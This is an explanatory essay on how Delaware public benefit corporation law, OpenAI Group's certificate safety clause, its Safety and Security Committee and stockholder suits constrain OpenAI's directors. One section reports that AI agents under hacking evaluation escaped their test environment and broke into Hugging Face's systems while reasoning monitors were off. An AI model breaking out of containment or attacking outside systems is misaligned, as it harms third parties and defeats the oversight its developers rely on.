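# Delaware public benefit corporation law and OpenAI Group PBC

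## What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation's directors

OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group) is the for-profit company that develops and sells OpenAI's artificial intelligence systems, including the chatbot ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit Delaware corporation that names a public benefit in its founding document and whose directors must take that benefit into account when managing it. The company took this form on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that its restructuring was complete. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation then held 26% of the shares (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according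 to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates that follows the restructuring.

The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms, and it can also remove them. It holds these powers through special shares, called Class N stock, and would keep them even if it sold its entire 26% stake, a point Bracy (2026) presses on securities regulators in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. In October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card*.

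OpenAI Group's directors are bound by three sets of rules: the statute, Subchapter XV of the Delaware General Corporation Law (§§ 361 to 368); the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state; and a pair of agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The certificate names the company's public benefit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (the mission), and requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues (the safety clause). The mission has no such priority on other issues, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out with some regret, giving lobbying as an example. The statute sets the directors' duty for lobbying, pricing, advertising and most other day-to-day business.

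### The duty of a conventional board

A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act for the benefit of someone whose affairs one manages. Corporate directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. Judges seldom second-guess a decision that meets both duties. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and without a personal stake. A stockholder who cannot rebut that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. To rebut it in Delaware by showing carelessness, the stockholder must show gross negligence.

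Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation must act for the benefit of its stockholders, and the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, applied that rule strictly in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued its directors on an unusual theory. The stockholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose money on their other holdings when Meta profits by damaging the rest of the economy, and that directors loyal to them must take that damage into account. Morris James (2024), a Delaware law firm, calls this the "diversified investor model" and contrasts it with the "single-firm model" that Delaware follows, in which directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. The court dismissed the case. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary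 Duties* (2024), published by Orrick, whose lawyers defended Meta's board, summarizes the ruling as holding that directors must aim at the long-term value of the company they serve and have no duty to run it for the good of the economy as a whole.

The case is a good contrast because the plaintiff asked Meta's directors to avoid harming others for the sake of stockholders' own wealth, not out of charity, and the court rejected even that claim. Directors have no duty to reduce harm to outsiders, but they may still choose to do so. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the opinion's broad phrasing obscures this distinction. A conventional board that turns down a profitable but harmful product can usually explain the refusal as good for the company in the long run, and the business judgment rule will protect it. But the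 board cannot treat the interests of outsiders as ends in themselves.

### The balance in § 365(a)

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter changes that end. Under § 361, a PBC remains subject to the general corporation law except where the subchapter imposes additional or different requirements, so the duties of care and loyalty still apply, as do the ordinary rules on board votes and stockholder suits. § 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation "intended to produce a public benefit" and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its certificate of incorporation must identify at least one specific public benefit. The section defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

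The duty itself is a single sentence in § 365(a). The board must manage the company in a manner that balances three things:

1. the stockholders' pecuniary interests;
2. the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
3. the public benefit that the certificate specifies.

Section 365(a) doesn't rank or weight the three interests, or set a minimum for any of them. The subchapter also doesn't define "materially affected", which for a company with OpenAI's reach could include much of the world's population. The most natural reading, which no court has had to rule on, is that a board may favor stockholders in one decision and the public benefit in the next, or favor the same interest many times in a row, as long as it really weighs the others. OpenAI describes a stricter duty, saying that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission". Section 365(a) requires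 the board to balance the interests, which allows it to decide against any one of them after weighing it.

### Section 365(b) and the first ruling on it

Section 365(b) protects directors in two ways. First, a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in anything else the company's conduct materially affects. People who have only such an interest therefore have no claim under the subchapter if the board weighs it badly. OpenAI Group's intended beneficiary is all of humanity, but under § 367 only stockholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

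The second protection applies against stockholders who can sue. When a decision involves the balance, a director "will be deemed to satisfy" fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Robert Greco and Wilson Guarnera, two Delaware practitioners, describe this as in effect a statutory business judgment rule (Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The statute goes further than the ordinary rule in one respect, because a director who meets its conditions has by definition committed no breach, so a claim that a third party aided the breach also fails.

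For thirteen years after Delaware introduced the form in 2013, there was no case law on what these words require. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery issued the first decision on PBC directors' fiduciary duties, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues. There appears to have been no second Delaware ruling on the balancing duty by early December 2026, and the state's Supreme Court has not addressed it.

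The company in the case, MPower Financing, is a PBC that lends to students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) gives the fullest account. In January 2025 MPower was about to fall below the minimum cash balance that its loan agreements required. Two existing lenders, who owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money if they could convert their debt into shares. Full conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company and reduce the other stockholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the committee had not searched the market hard enough.

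If MPower had been a conventional corporation, the plaintiffs could have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision that requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict § 365(a). He left open whether judges should still review the sale of a PBC more closely than usual, by asking whether the directors' balancing fell outside a range of reasonableness. He did not need to decide this because the plaintiffs' claims failed under § 365(b).

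Cook's reasoning on § 365(b) matters well beyond corporate sales. The plaintiff must plead facts showing that the protection does not apply. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* conceded that the committee was disinterested, so the remaining question was whether it was informed. Cook reasoned that because the directors had three interests to balance, a complaint about how they informed themselves had to address all three, and this one addressed only price. The plaintiffs also argued that "no balancing occurred", but they raised this late and without supporting facts.

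In Sidley's summary, a plaintiff must show that directors failed to inform themselves "as to all three" interests. The court seems unlikely to have meant this literally, because a board that studied its revenue carefully but learned nothing about its public benefit would then count as informed, which would defeat the provision's purpose. On a milder reading, a plaintiff must address the balance as a whole but can then rely on the directors' ignorance of any one interest. This reading fits the facts equally well, since the MPower plaintiffs attacked one interest and did not address the others until too late. A stockholder who complained that OpenAI Group's board had ignored the mission would need the milder reading to be correct.

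Cook was stricter on the last condition. He interpreted a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" as corporate waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives. MPower had received money that it badly needed, so there was no waste. Because waste depends on what the company receives, a decision that earns a great deal by sacrificing the public benefit would never fail this condition under Cook's interpretation. Cook was not presented with such a decision, and a court that was might instead ask whether a sensible person balancing all three interests could approve it.

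### Damages, injunctions and the 2020 amendments

If a plaintiff gets past § 365(b), what the court can order depends on § 365(c) and on § 102(b)(7), a provision elsewhere in the corporation law. Section 102(b)(7) allows a certificate of incorporation to free directors from paying damages for breaches of duty, which lawyers call exculpation. A certificate cannot exculpate disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law. In practice, then, exculpation covers breaches of the duty of care, and whether directors can owe damages under such a certificate depends on how the court classifies the breach.

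Under § 365(c), if a PBC director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or of § 145, which governs when a company may cover its directors' legal costs, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Owning the company's stock is not in itself a conflict unless it would be one in a conventional corporation. So if a PBC's certificate contains an exculpation clause and does not reverse the rule in § 365(c), directors without a conflict will almost never pay damages for neglecting the public benefit. Such clauses are customary, and Simmerman and colleagues note that Cook thought MPower's would probably have protected its committee too. Even without such a clause, damages would be hard to prove, because a board that neglects its mission to earn more has not obviously caused the company a loss.

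A court could still use an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, to halt a decision or send it back to the board without making any director pay damages. Exculpation under § 102(b)(7) covers only monetary damages, and § 365(c) applies only for the purposes of exculpation and legal costs, so neither makes a failure to balance lawful. Section 367 also refers to actions "to enforce the balancing requirement", which suggests that a remedy exists. The court would first have to find a breach, however, and a board that satisfies § 365(b) has not committed one.

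In 2020 Delaware's legislature made the rule in § 365(c) the default, so a PBC no longer has to write the protection into its certificate, though it can still use the certificate to opt out. The same amendments made it easier to become a PBC or to stop being one. Under the old § 363, which Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) preserves, a conventional corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a PBC. A majority is now enough to convert in either direction, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) confirms. The legislature also repealed § 363(b), under which stockholders who objected to a conversion could in some cases demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. That prospect seems to have deterred some companies, according to JD Supra.

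For OpenAI Group, the rules on dropping the public benefit form matter most, and they give the mission little protection. If votes had followed shareholdings at the time of the restructuring, stockholders other than the Foundation would have had 74%, enough to drop the form even under the old two-thirds rule. OpenAI's agreements make this harder. Under the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to amend the article of the certificate that states the mission, as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock.

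### An example: advertisements in ChatGPT

Suppose OpenAI Group's management asks the board to approve showing advertisements next to ChatGPT's answers to users who pay nothing. This hypothetical raises no safety or security issue, so the safety clause does not apply and § 365 governs.

Under § 365(a), the stockholders' interest is the advertising revenue, less whatever the company loses when annoyed users move to a competitor. The people materially affected would include users whose conversations become valuable to advertisers, and perhaps small businesses that cannot afford to appear beside an answer when their larger rivals can. The statute does not list these people, so the board has to decide who they are. Advertising could serve the mission by paying for a free service that reaches people who would never buy a subscription, but it could also give the company a reason to slant its answers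 in advertisers' favor. The board may lawfully approve or reject the plan. If it rejects the plan, it can record that the mission outweighed the money, whereas a conventional board would have to argue that keeping users' trust is more profitable in the long run.

Under § 365(b) the board's protection depends on what it knew and who voted. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to show in their minutes and board papers that they considered each of the three interests. For the advertising plan a sound file might contain:

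- a revenue forecast with and without advertisements, including the effect on subscriptions;
- results from a trial of whether advertisements changed the answers, or how far users trusted them;
- a plain account of what advertisers would learn about users;
- an estimate of how many people would lose free access if the board said no;
- at least one alternative, such as keeping advertisements away from medical and financial questions;
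- minutes that record the discussion and the reasons for the choice.

Each director would also have to be disinterested. Under § 365(c), holding OpenAI Group stock is no obstacle, but business ties might be. Not For Private Gain notes that two of the newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Running a company that buys OpenAI's software hardly gives a director a stake in a vote on advertising. But if the company were negotiating a discount as one of the first advertisers, the director would have a stake, and it would be prudent to leave the room, as two directors with ties to one of the lenders did at MPower.

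The plan is safe from challenge with that file and those abstentions, even if the trial showed that advertisements made the answers somewhat worse and the directors went ahead for the money. The directors were informed and disinterested, and a plan that brings in revenue is not waste.

Without the file, the directors might see only a revenue forecast, never discuss users or the mission, and approve the plan in ten minutes. On the milder reading of *Drakes Landing*, that decision would fail because the directors did not inform themselves about two of the three interests. They would still owe no damages if the certificate exculpates them and leaves § 365(c) as it stands. A stockholder with enough shares could ask the court to suspend the advertisements until the board had balanced the interests. The board could then commission the missing studies, discuss them properly and approve the same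 plan.

A director who voted while hiding a stake in an advertiser would lose the protection of § 365(b), though colleagues without a conflict could keep it, because the provision applies to each director separately. Section 365(c) also applies only in the absence of a conflict, so the director could be liable for damages for disloyalty.

The hardest case is a well-informed board with no conflicts of interest that records in its minutes that the mission has no bearing on commercial decisions. This refusal to balance at all directly contradicts § 365(a), but it is unclear whether the directors would owe damages. Section 365(c) prevents a court from treating the refusal as bad faith or disloyalty, but it does not mention the other exceptions to exculpation in § 102(b)(7), which include a knowing violation of law. A plaintiff could argue that directors who know of the balancing duty and reject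 it in writing have knowingly violated the law. The directors would reply that this argument would restore the liability that the legislature removed in 2020. No Delaware court has had to decide the question.

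## OpenAI's mission clause and its special rule for safety decisions

Because § 365(a) gives directors so much freedom, OpenAI Group differs from other PBCs mainly because of its certificate of incorporation. New York University's Grunin Center similarly concludes from OpenAI's restructuring, in *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), that how well the PBC form works depends heavily on how each company drafts its certificate. Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate, filed on 28 October 2025, contains both the mission and the safety clause.

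### The wording of the mission

Fried and Reiter (2026) quote the article at length in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The article commits the company to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research, and labels this commitment the "Mission". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. A separate sentence says the company "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits", for example through research on safety policy.

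The mission appears to qualify as a public benefit under § 362, since humanity is the largest group of people a company could benefit. The mission is less obviously "specific", as § 362(a)(1) requires, but the statute sets no standard for specificity, and no Delaware court appears to have rejected a stated benefit as too vague.

The mission is a weak test of conduct because it can support opposite decisions. OpenAI Group's directors could defend releasing a new model quickly as spreading the benefits of AI, or releasing it slowly as preventing harm. By contrast, a company that promised clean water to a named district could count the households it served. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty to humanity, which OpenAI professes in its published principles, can constrain anyone. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in an abstract on LexBlog that such a diffuse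 mission, combined with a profit motive, leaves no benchmark for testing how directors balance the two. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published by Tech Policy Press, had urged OpenAI to spell out in the certificate what safe AGI and a benefit to all would mean.

The mission also concerns AGI, and OpenAI's current products may not be AGI. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in an August 2026 interview that the company would have built something he considered AGI before 2027, at least for internal use. Read literally, the mission makes harm from an ordinary chatbot relevant only if that harm affects whether AGI will benefit humanity. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General partly fills this gap by committing the company to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others from both AI and AGI.

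### The missing word "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, argues in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that it will be hard to hold the board of either the Foundation or OpenAI Group accountable for safety, since neither organization's mission mentions it. Ebrahim compared the mission statements in the nonprofit's tax filings. The filing for 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, used the present wording, which leaves out both safety and financial return.

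Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, checked the filings back to 2016 and found a reference to safety in all but the last. She also quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had rephrased the mission but still planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

The tax filings do not reliably show what changed legally, however. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published six months before the restructuring, already quoted the nonprofit's certificate as stating its purpose in the current wording, without "safely". The California agreement kept that purpose and required OpenAI Group to adopt an identical one. The restructuring therefore did not remove safety from the legally binding mission. The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" reflects a more substantial change, because the nonprofit's certificate rules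 out private gain, which a company with investors cannot do.

Ebrahim is right about the text in a narrow sense, because "safely" appears in Article III only in the sentence about what the company may do, not in the definition of the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice, however, describes the nonprofit's mission as including safe development. That reading is probably better, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity. The safety clause, which Ebrahim lists among the conditions designed to promote safety, also supports it, because requiring directors to decide safety issues by the mission alone would make little sense if the mission had nothing to do with safety.

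### How the safety clause works

The clause applies to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues the directors "must solely consider the Mission". Of the three interests in § 365(a), they may therefore consider only the public benefit, and not the stockholders' financial interests or the best interests of people whom the company materially affects. This means that users whom an unsafe model might injure count only as members of humanity.

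Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes gives dangerous advice, and that fixing it would delay the release by three months and cost $2 billion in revenue. Under § 365(a) alone, the board could weigh the $2 billion against the danger and release the model. Under the safety clause, it must ignore the stockholders' $2 billion. The clause does not require the safest choice, so the board could still approve the release if it believed three months of wider access would do humanity more good than the flaw would do harm.

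Directors might also argue that the lost revenue would have paid for research that serves the mission. The clause bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it does not expressly stop them from considering whether the company can afford its work. If a court accepted this argument readily, directors could weigh revenue in most safety decisions by describing it as funding for the mission.

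Article III also says that directors fulfil their fiduciary duties by complying with the safety rule, and that neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for doing so. If this provision is valid, an investor who lost money because the board held back a dangerous model would have no claim. The provision neither excuses nor penalizes directors who let money influence a safety decision.

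OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". The California agreement partly answers this by applying the rule to everything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and to OpenAI Group's board decisions on the same matters. On one reading, the committee can bring an issue under the clause by acting on it. Otherwise, the board presumably decides for itself whether an issue concerns safety, and therefore whether it may consider money.

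The clause does not expressly cover lobbying, even against a safety law. It is also unclear how the clause applies to the contract that OpenAI signed with the US Department of War in February 2026. According to the Grunin Center, Anthropic, a rival developer, had refused a similar contract because of concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Many people would call those safety issues, but it is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract.

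### Whether a certificate can displace the balancing duty

The safety clause forbids the board from considering two of the three interests that § 365(a) requires it to balance. No Delaware court has ruled on whether a certificate of incorporation can do this.

The argument for the clause starts from § 141(a), under which the board manages a corporation except as the corporation law or the certificate provides otherwise. Both agreements with the attorneys general describe the clause as consistent with that section. The clause opens with the words "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors referenced in the preceding paragraph". These words make more sense as a statement that the balance for safety issues was settled in advance, wholly in favor of the mission, than as an instruction to the board, which would require directors to consider the stockholders' financial interests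 and then disregard them. Section 365(a) doesn't assign weights to the three interests the board must balance, and it concerns the management of the company as a whole. A board that decides safety issues by the mission alone, and weighs all three interests on other issues, is arguably still balancing them.

However, § 365(c) expressly allows a certificate to change its rule and § 365(a) does not, which suggests that the legislature meant the balancing duty to be mandatory. Section 141(a) is mainly about who runs a corporation, so a court might hesitate to treat it as permission to change what directors must consider. Also, a balance struck in October 2025 cannot take into account what the board learns later.

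Writers on OpenAI generally assume that the certificate can override the directors' default obligations. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate modified those obligations, which implies that it could. Fried and Reiter likewise treat the mission as the directors' only legal concern on safety.

If a court struck the clause down, the board could still put the mission first on safety issues, because § 365(a) permits that, but it would no longer have to. Directors who had obeyed the clause might also lose the protection of § 365(b), because they would have ignored one of the three interests, which is enough to lose it on the milder reading of *Drakes Landing*.

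### What protects the mission and the safety clause

Both provisions are in Article III, so the Foundation can veto amendments to either. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the Foundation can also veto any sale of the company or its material assets, any issue of more Class N stock and, with a narrow exception, the creation of any other stock that votes on directors. Without the two vetoes over stock, OpenAI Group could dilute the Foundation's power to choose the directors who apply Article III, even if the article itself stayed the same.

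The Foundation keeps its vetoes and its sole power to appoint directors only while it holds Class N stock. One share is enough to control director elections, according to Fried and Reiter, but the Foundation's board can give up the stock. It can also consent to a change in the mission, but must first give the attorneys general at least 21 days' notice. What the attorneys general could do in response would depend on state law.

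OpenAI confirms that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter say this vote excludes the Foundation's shares, while Not For Private Gain describes a vote in which the Foundation's stake would make removal harder.

If Fried and Reiter are right, and if each share carries one vote, Microsoft could have blocked the removal of a director under the shareholdings of October 2025. Removal would have required about 49 of the 74 percentage points that the Foundation did not own. Microsoft held 27 of those points, which left the other stockholders with only 47. With Microsoft's support, removal would have required just under half of the other stockholders' shares.

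Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove directors who seem too attached to the mission. Fried and Reiter think removal would have little effect, because the Foundation can immediately appoint a like-minded replacement. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wants to stay.

### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter is separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often also call a "charter". It sets out the principles OpenAI says it will follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI promises in it that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI says it is concerned that a race in the final stages would leave too little time for safety precautions.

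This promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate. Not For Private Gain points out that it would have to be there to bind the company legally. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the omission. One plausible reason is that investors would object to a certificate that could oblige the company to quit the race they are funding. The attorneys general accepted a weaker commitment. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, and describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice presents this requirement as a commitment to use those principles.

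The OpenAI Charter could still influence how a court interprets the mission. Not For Private Gain stresses that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it, and the Charter's promise to assist a rival supports that reading. If the board treated a decision to stop competing as a safety issue, the safety clause would require it to disregard the stockholders' losses. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it would carry out the promise, including who would decide whether a rival qualified.

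### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so it needs a legal basis for authority over OpenAI Group, which is a separate company. The California agreement therefore requires the two organizations to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer, and he receives the same information as its directors.

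The committee's exact powers depend on this contract and on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI has published neither document. The California Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendments, and to advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The contract is still easier to change than Article III, because the two parties can amend it and largely the same people direct both parties. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

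The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff, although the agreements would allow it to. OpenAI Group must provide the personnel and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. The Foundation has a financial reason to favor speed, since it will receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

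The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's own testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. The public does not know why the committee made those requests or how serious the risks were.

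At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark is weak evidence about the committee, but it fits poorly with the role the agreements give the Foundation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The hardest test of these arrangements so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain's review, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

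Staff had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not run its usual monitors of the models' reasoning during these tests.

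OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the intrusion. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether it had a say in the decision to resume testing. The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because the attack happened during testing. Its authority to oversee safety practices in model development would have covered the tests, but it could have acted only if it knew about the problem.

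Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety clause, partly because of this incident. The public evidence does not establish a breach, because the clause governs what directors consider and the published accounts mostly describe decisions by staff. If those decisions never reached the board, the directors had no opportunity to weigh money against the mission. The clause does not specify which safety decisions must go to the board, so a serious failure can occur without any director violating the clause.

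In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, a model it had not yet released, until the work met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It is not publicly known whether the committee required the pause.

The agreements require OpenAI Group to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to explain the committee's part in the decisions that led to the intrusion. But as the Grunin Center notes, the agreements set no metrics or outside benchmark for these reports, so OpenAI Group could arguably meet the requirement without discussing the committee.

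## Who can take OpenAI's directors to court

Only stockholders can sue over the balance that § 365(a) requires, and few of OpenAI Group's stockholders own enough shares to do so. More of them would qualify if the company listed its shares on a stock exchange.

### The 2% threshold

Section 367 of the Delaware Code bars any action to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million figure therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

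The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. A funding round in November 2026 valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

| Value of OpenAI Group | Value of a 2% stake (unlisted) | $2 million as a share of the company (listed) |
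|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $10 billion | 0.0004% |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $25 billion | 0.00016% |

At the latest valuation, a listing would make the minimum holding 12,500 times smaller.

At least three holders appear to exceed 2%. Microsoft and the Foundation are well above it, though new share issues have probably reduced their stakes since October 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, held about 13% in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). Other investors may also qualify. Employees could pool their shares, but they would need 2,500 people with $10 million of stock each to reach $25 billion, and unexercised options would not count as outstanding shares.

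Microsoft, SoftBank and the OpenAI Foundation are all unlikely to sue on behalf of the mission. Microsoft and SoftBank invested to make money, and if they sued, it would more likely be because the board had given stockholders' interests too little weight, which § 365(a) also forbids. The Foundation can replace directors without going to court.

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year because of the company's safety work, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Critics worry that a listing would increase the pressure to make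 a profit. A listing would also leave thousands of people with enough stock to sue over the mission.

### A suit over the advertising decision

Suppose OpenAI Group is publicly listed and its board approves the ChatGPT advertising plan after looking only at a revenue forecast. A former employee with $3 million of stock wants to challenge the decision.

The former employee's holding satisfies § 367. If the suit is derivative, meaning that the stockholder brings it on the company's behalf, § 327 of the corporation law also requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the decision. Section 367 concerns only what the plaintiff owns on the day of filing. An employee who already owned stock when the board made a decision in 2026 could therefore wait for the listing and sue then, provided the suit was filed within the period Delaware courts usually allow, which is about three years.

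The former employee next needs evidence of what the directors knew. Under § 220, stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records, including board minutes, however few shares they own. If the minutes record only a revenue forecast, they would be the best evidence in the case.

The demand requirement may be the hardest step. A derivative claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company should sue. The plaintiff must either ask the board to sue or plead specific facts showing that asking would be futile. Under a test the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2021, asking is futile if at least half of the directors gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone in either position. Directors who approved advertisements in haste gained nothing personally and, under a customary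 exculpation clause, face almost no liability, so the demand requirement could defeat even a suit that asks only for an injunction.

A direct suit, in which stockholders assert their own rights, would avoid the demand requirement. Section 367 mentions "individual" actions, so the legislature evidently thought some balancing suits might be direct. The stockholders would still have to show an injury to themselves that is separate from any harm to the company, but a board that ignores its mission mostly harms other people. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a claim that a board failed to balance competing interests is direct or derivative.

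If the case survived, the plaintiff would have to overcome § 365(b), probably by relying on the milder reading of *Drakes Landing*. Even a win might only delay the advertisements. Few lawyers would take such a case in the hope of a fee, since it would probably recover no money.

### Directors with other interests

The situation is different if directors have a personal stake in the decision. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several such stakes, drawing on documents from *Musk v. Altman*. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

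The advocacy page calls this a pattern of self-dealing. Legally, much depends on whether these directors disclosed their stakes and stayed out of the decisions.

Suppose a stockholder claims that OpenAI Group overpaid Cerebras to enrich Altman and D'Angelo. This is an ordinary claim of disloyalty, not an action to enforce the balancing requirement, so on a plain reading § 367 does not apply. A stockholder who owned a single share at the time of the transaction could sue. Neither § 365(b) nor exculpation would protect a disloyal director.

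The directors could still rely on § 144, which Delaware's legislature rewrote in 2025. It protects a transaction in which some directors have an interest if the disinterested directors know the material facts and a majority of them approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If two of the nine directors had a conflict, the other seven could approve the contract. The plaintiff would have to show that those seven were poorly informed or had conflicts of their own.

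Directors who sit on both boards face a different conflict. They owe full loyalty to both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, whose interests are sometimes opposed, for example over how many staff the company must lend the Foundation free of charge. But the two organizations have much the same interests in the advertising plan, so a plaintiff challenging it would gain little by pointing to the shared directors.

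To limit these conflicts, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties and requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. However, OpenAI Group's own board decides who counts as independent, and Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment.

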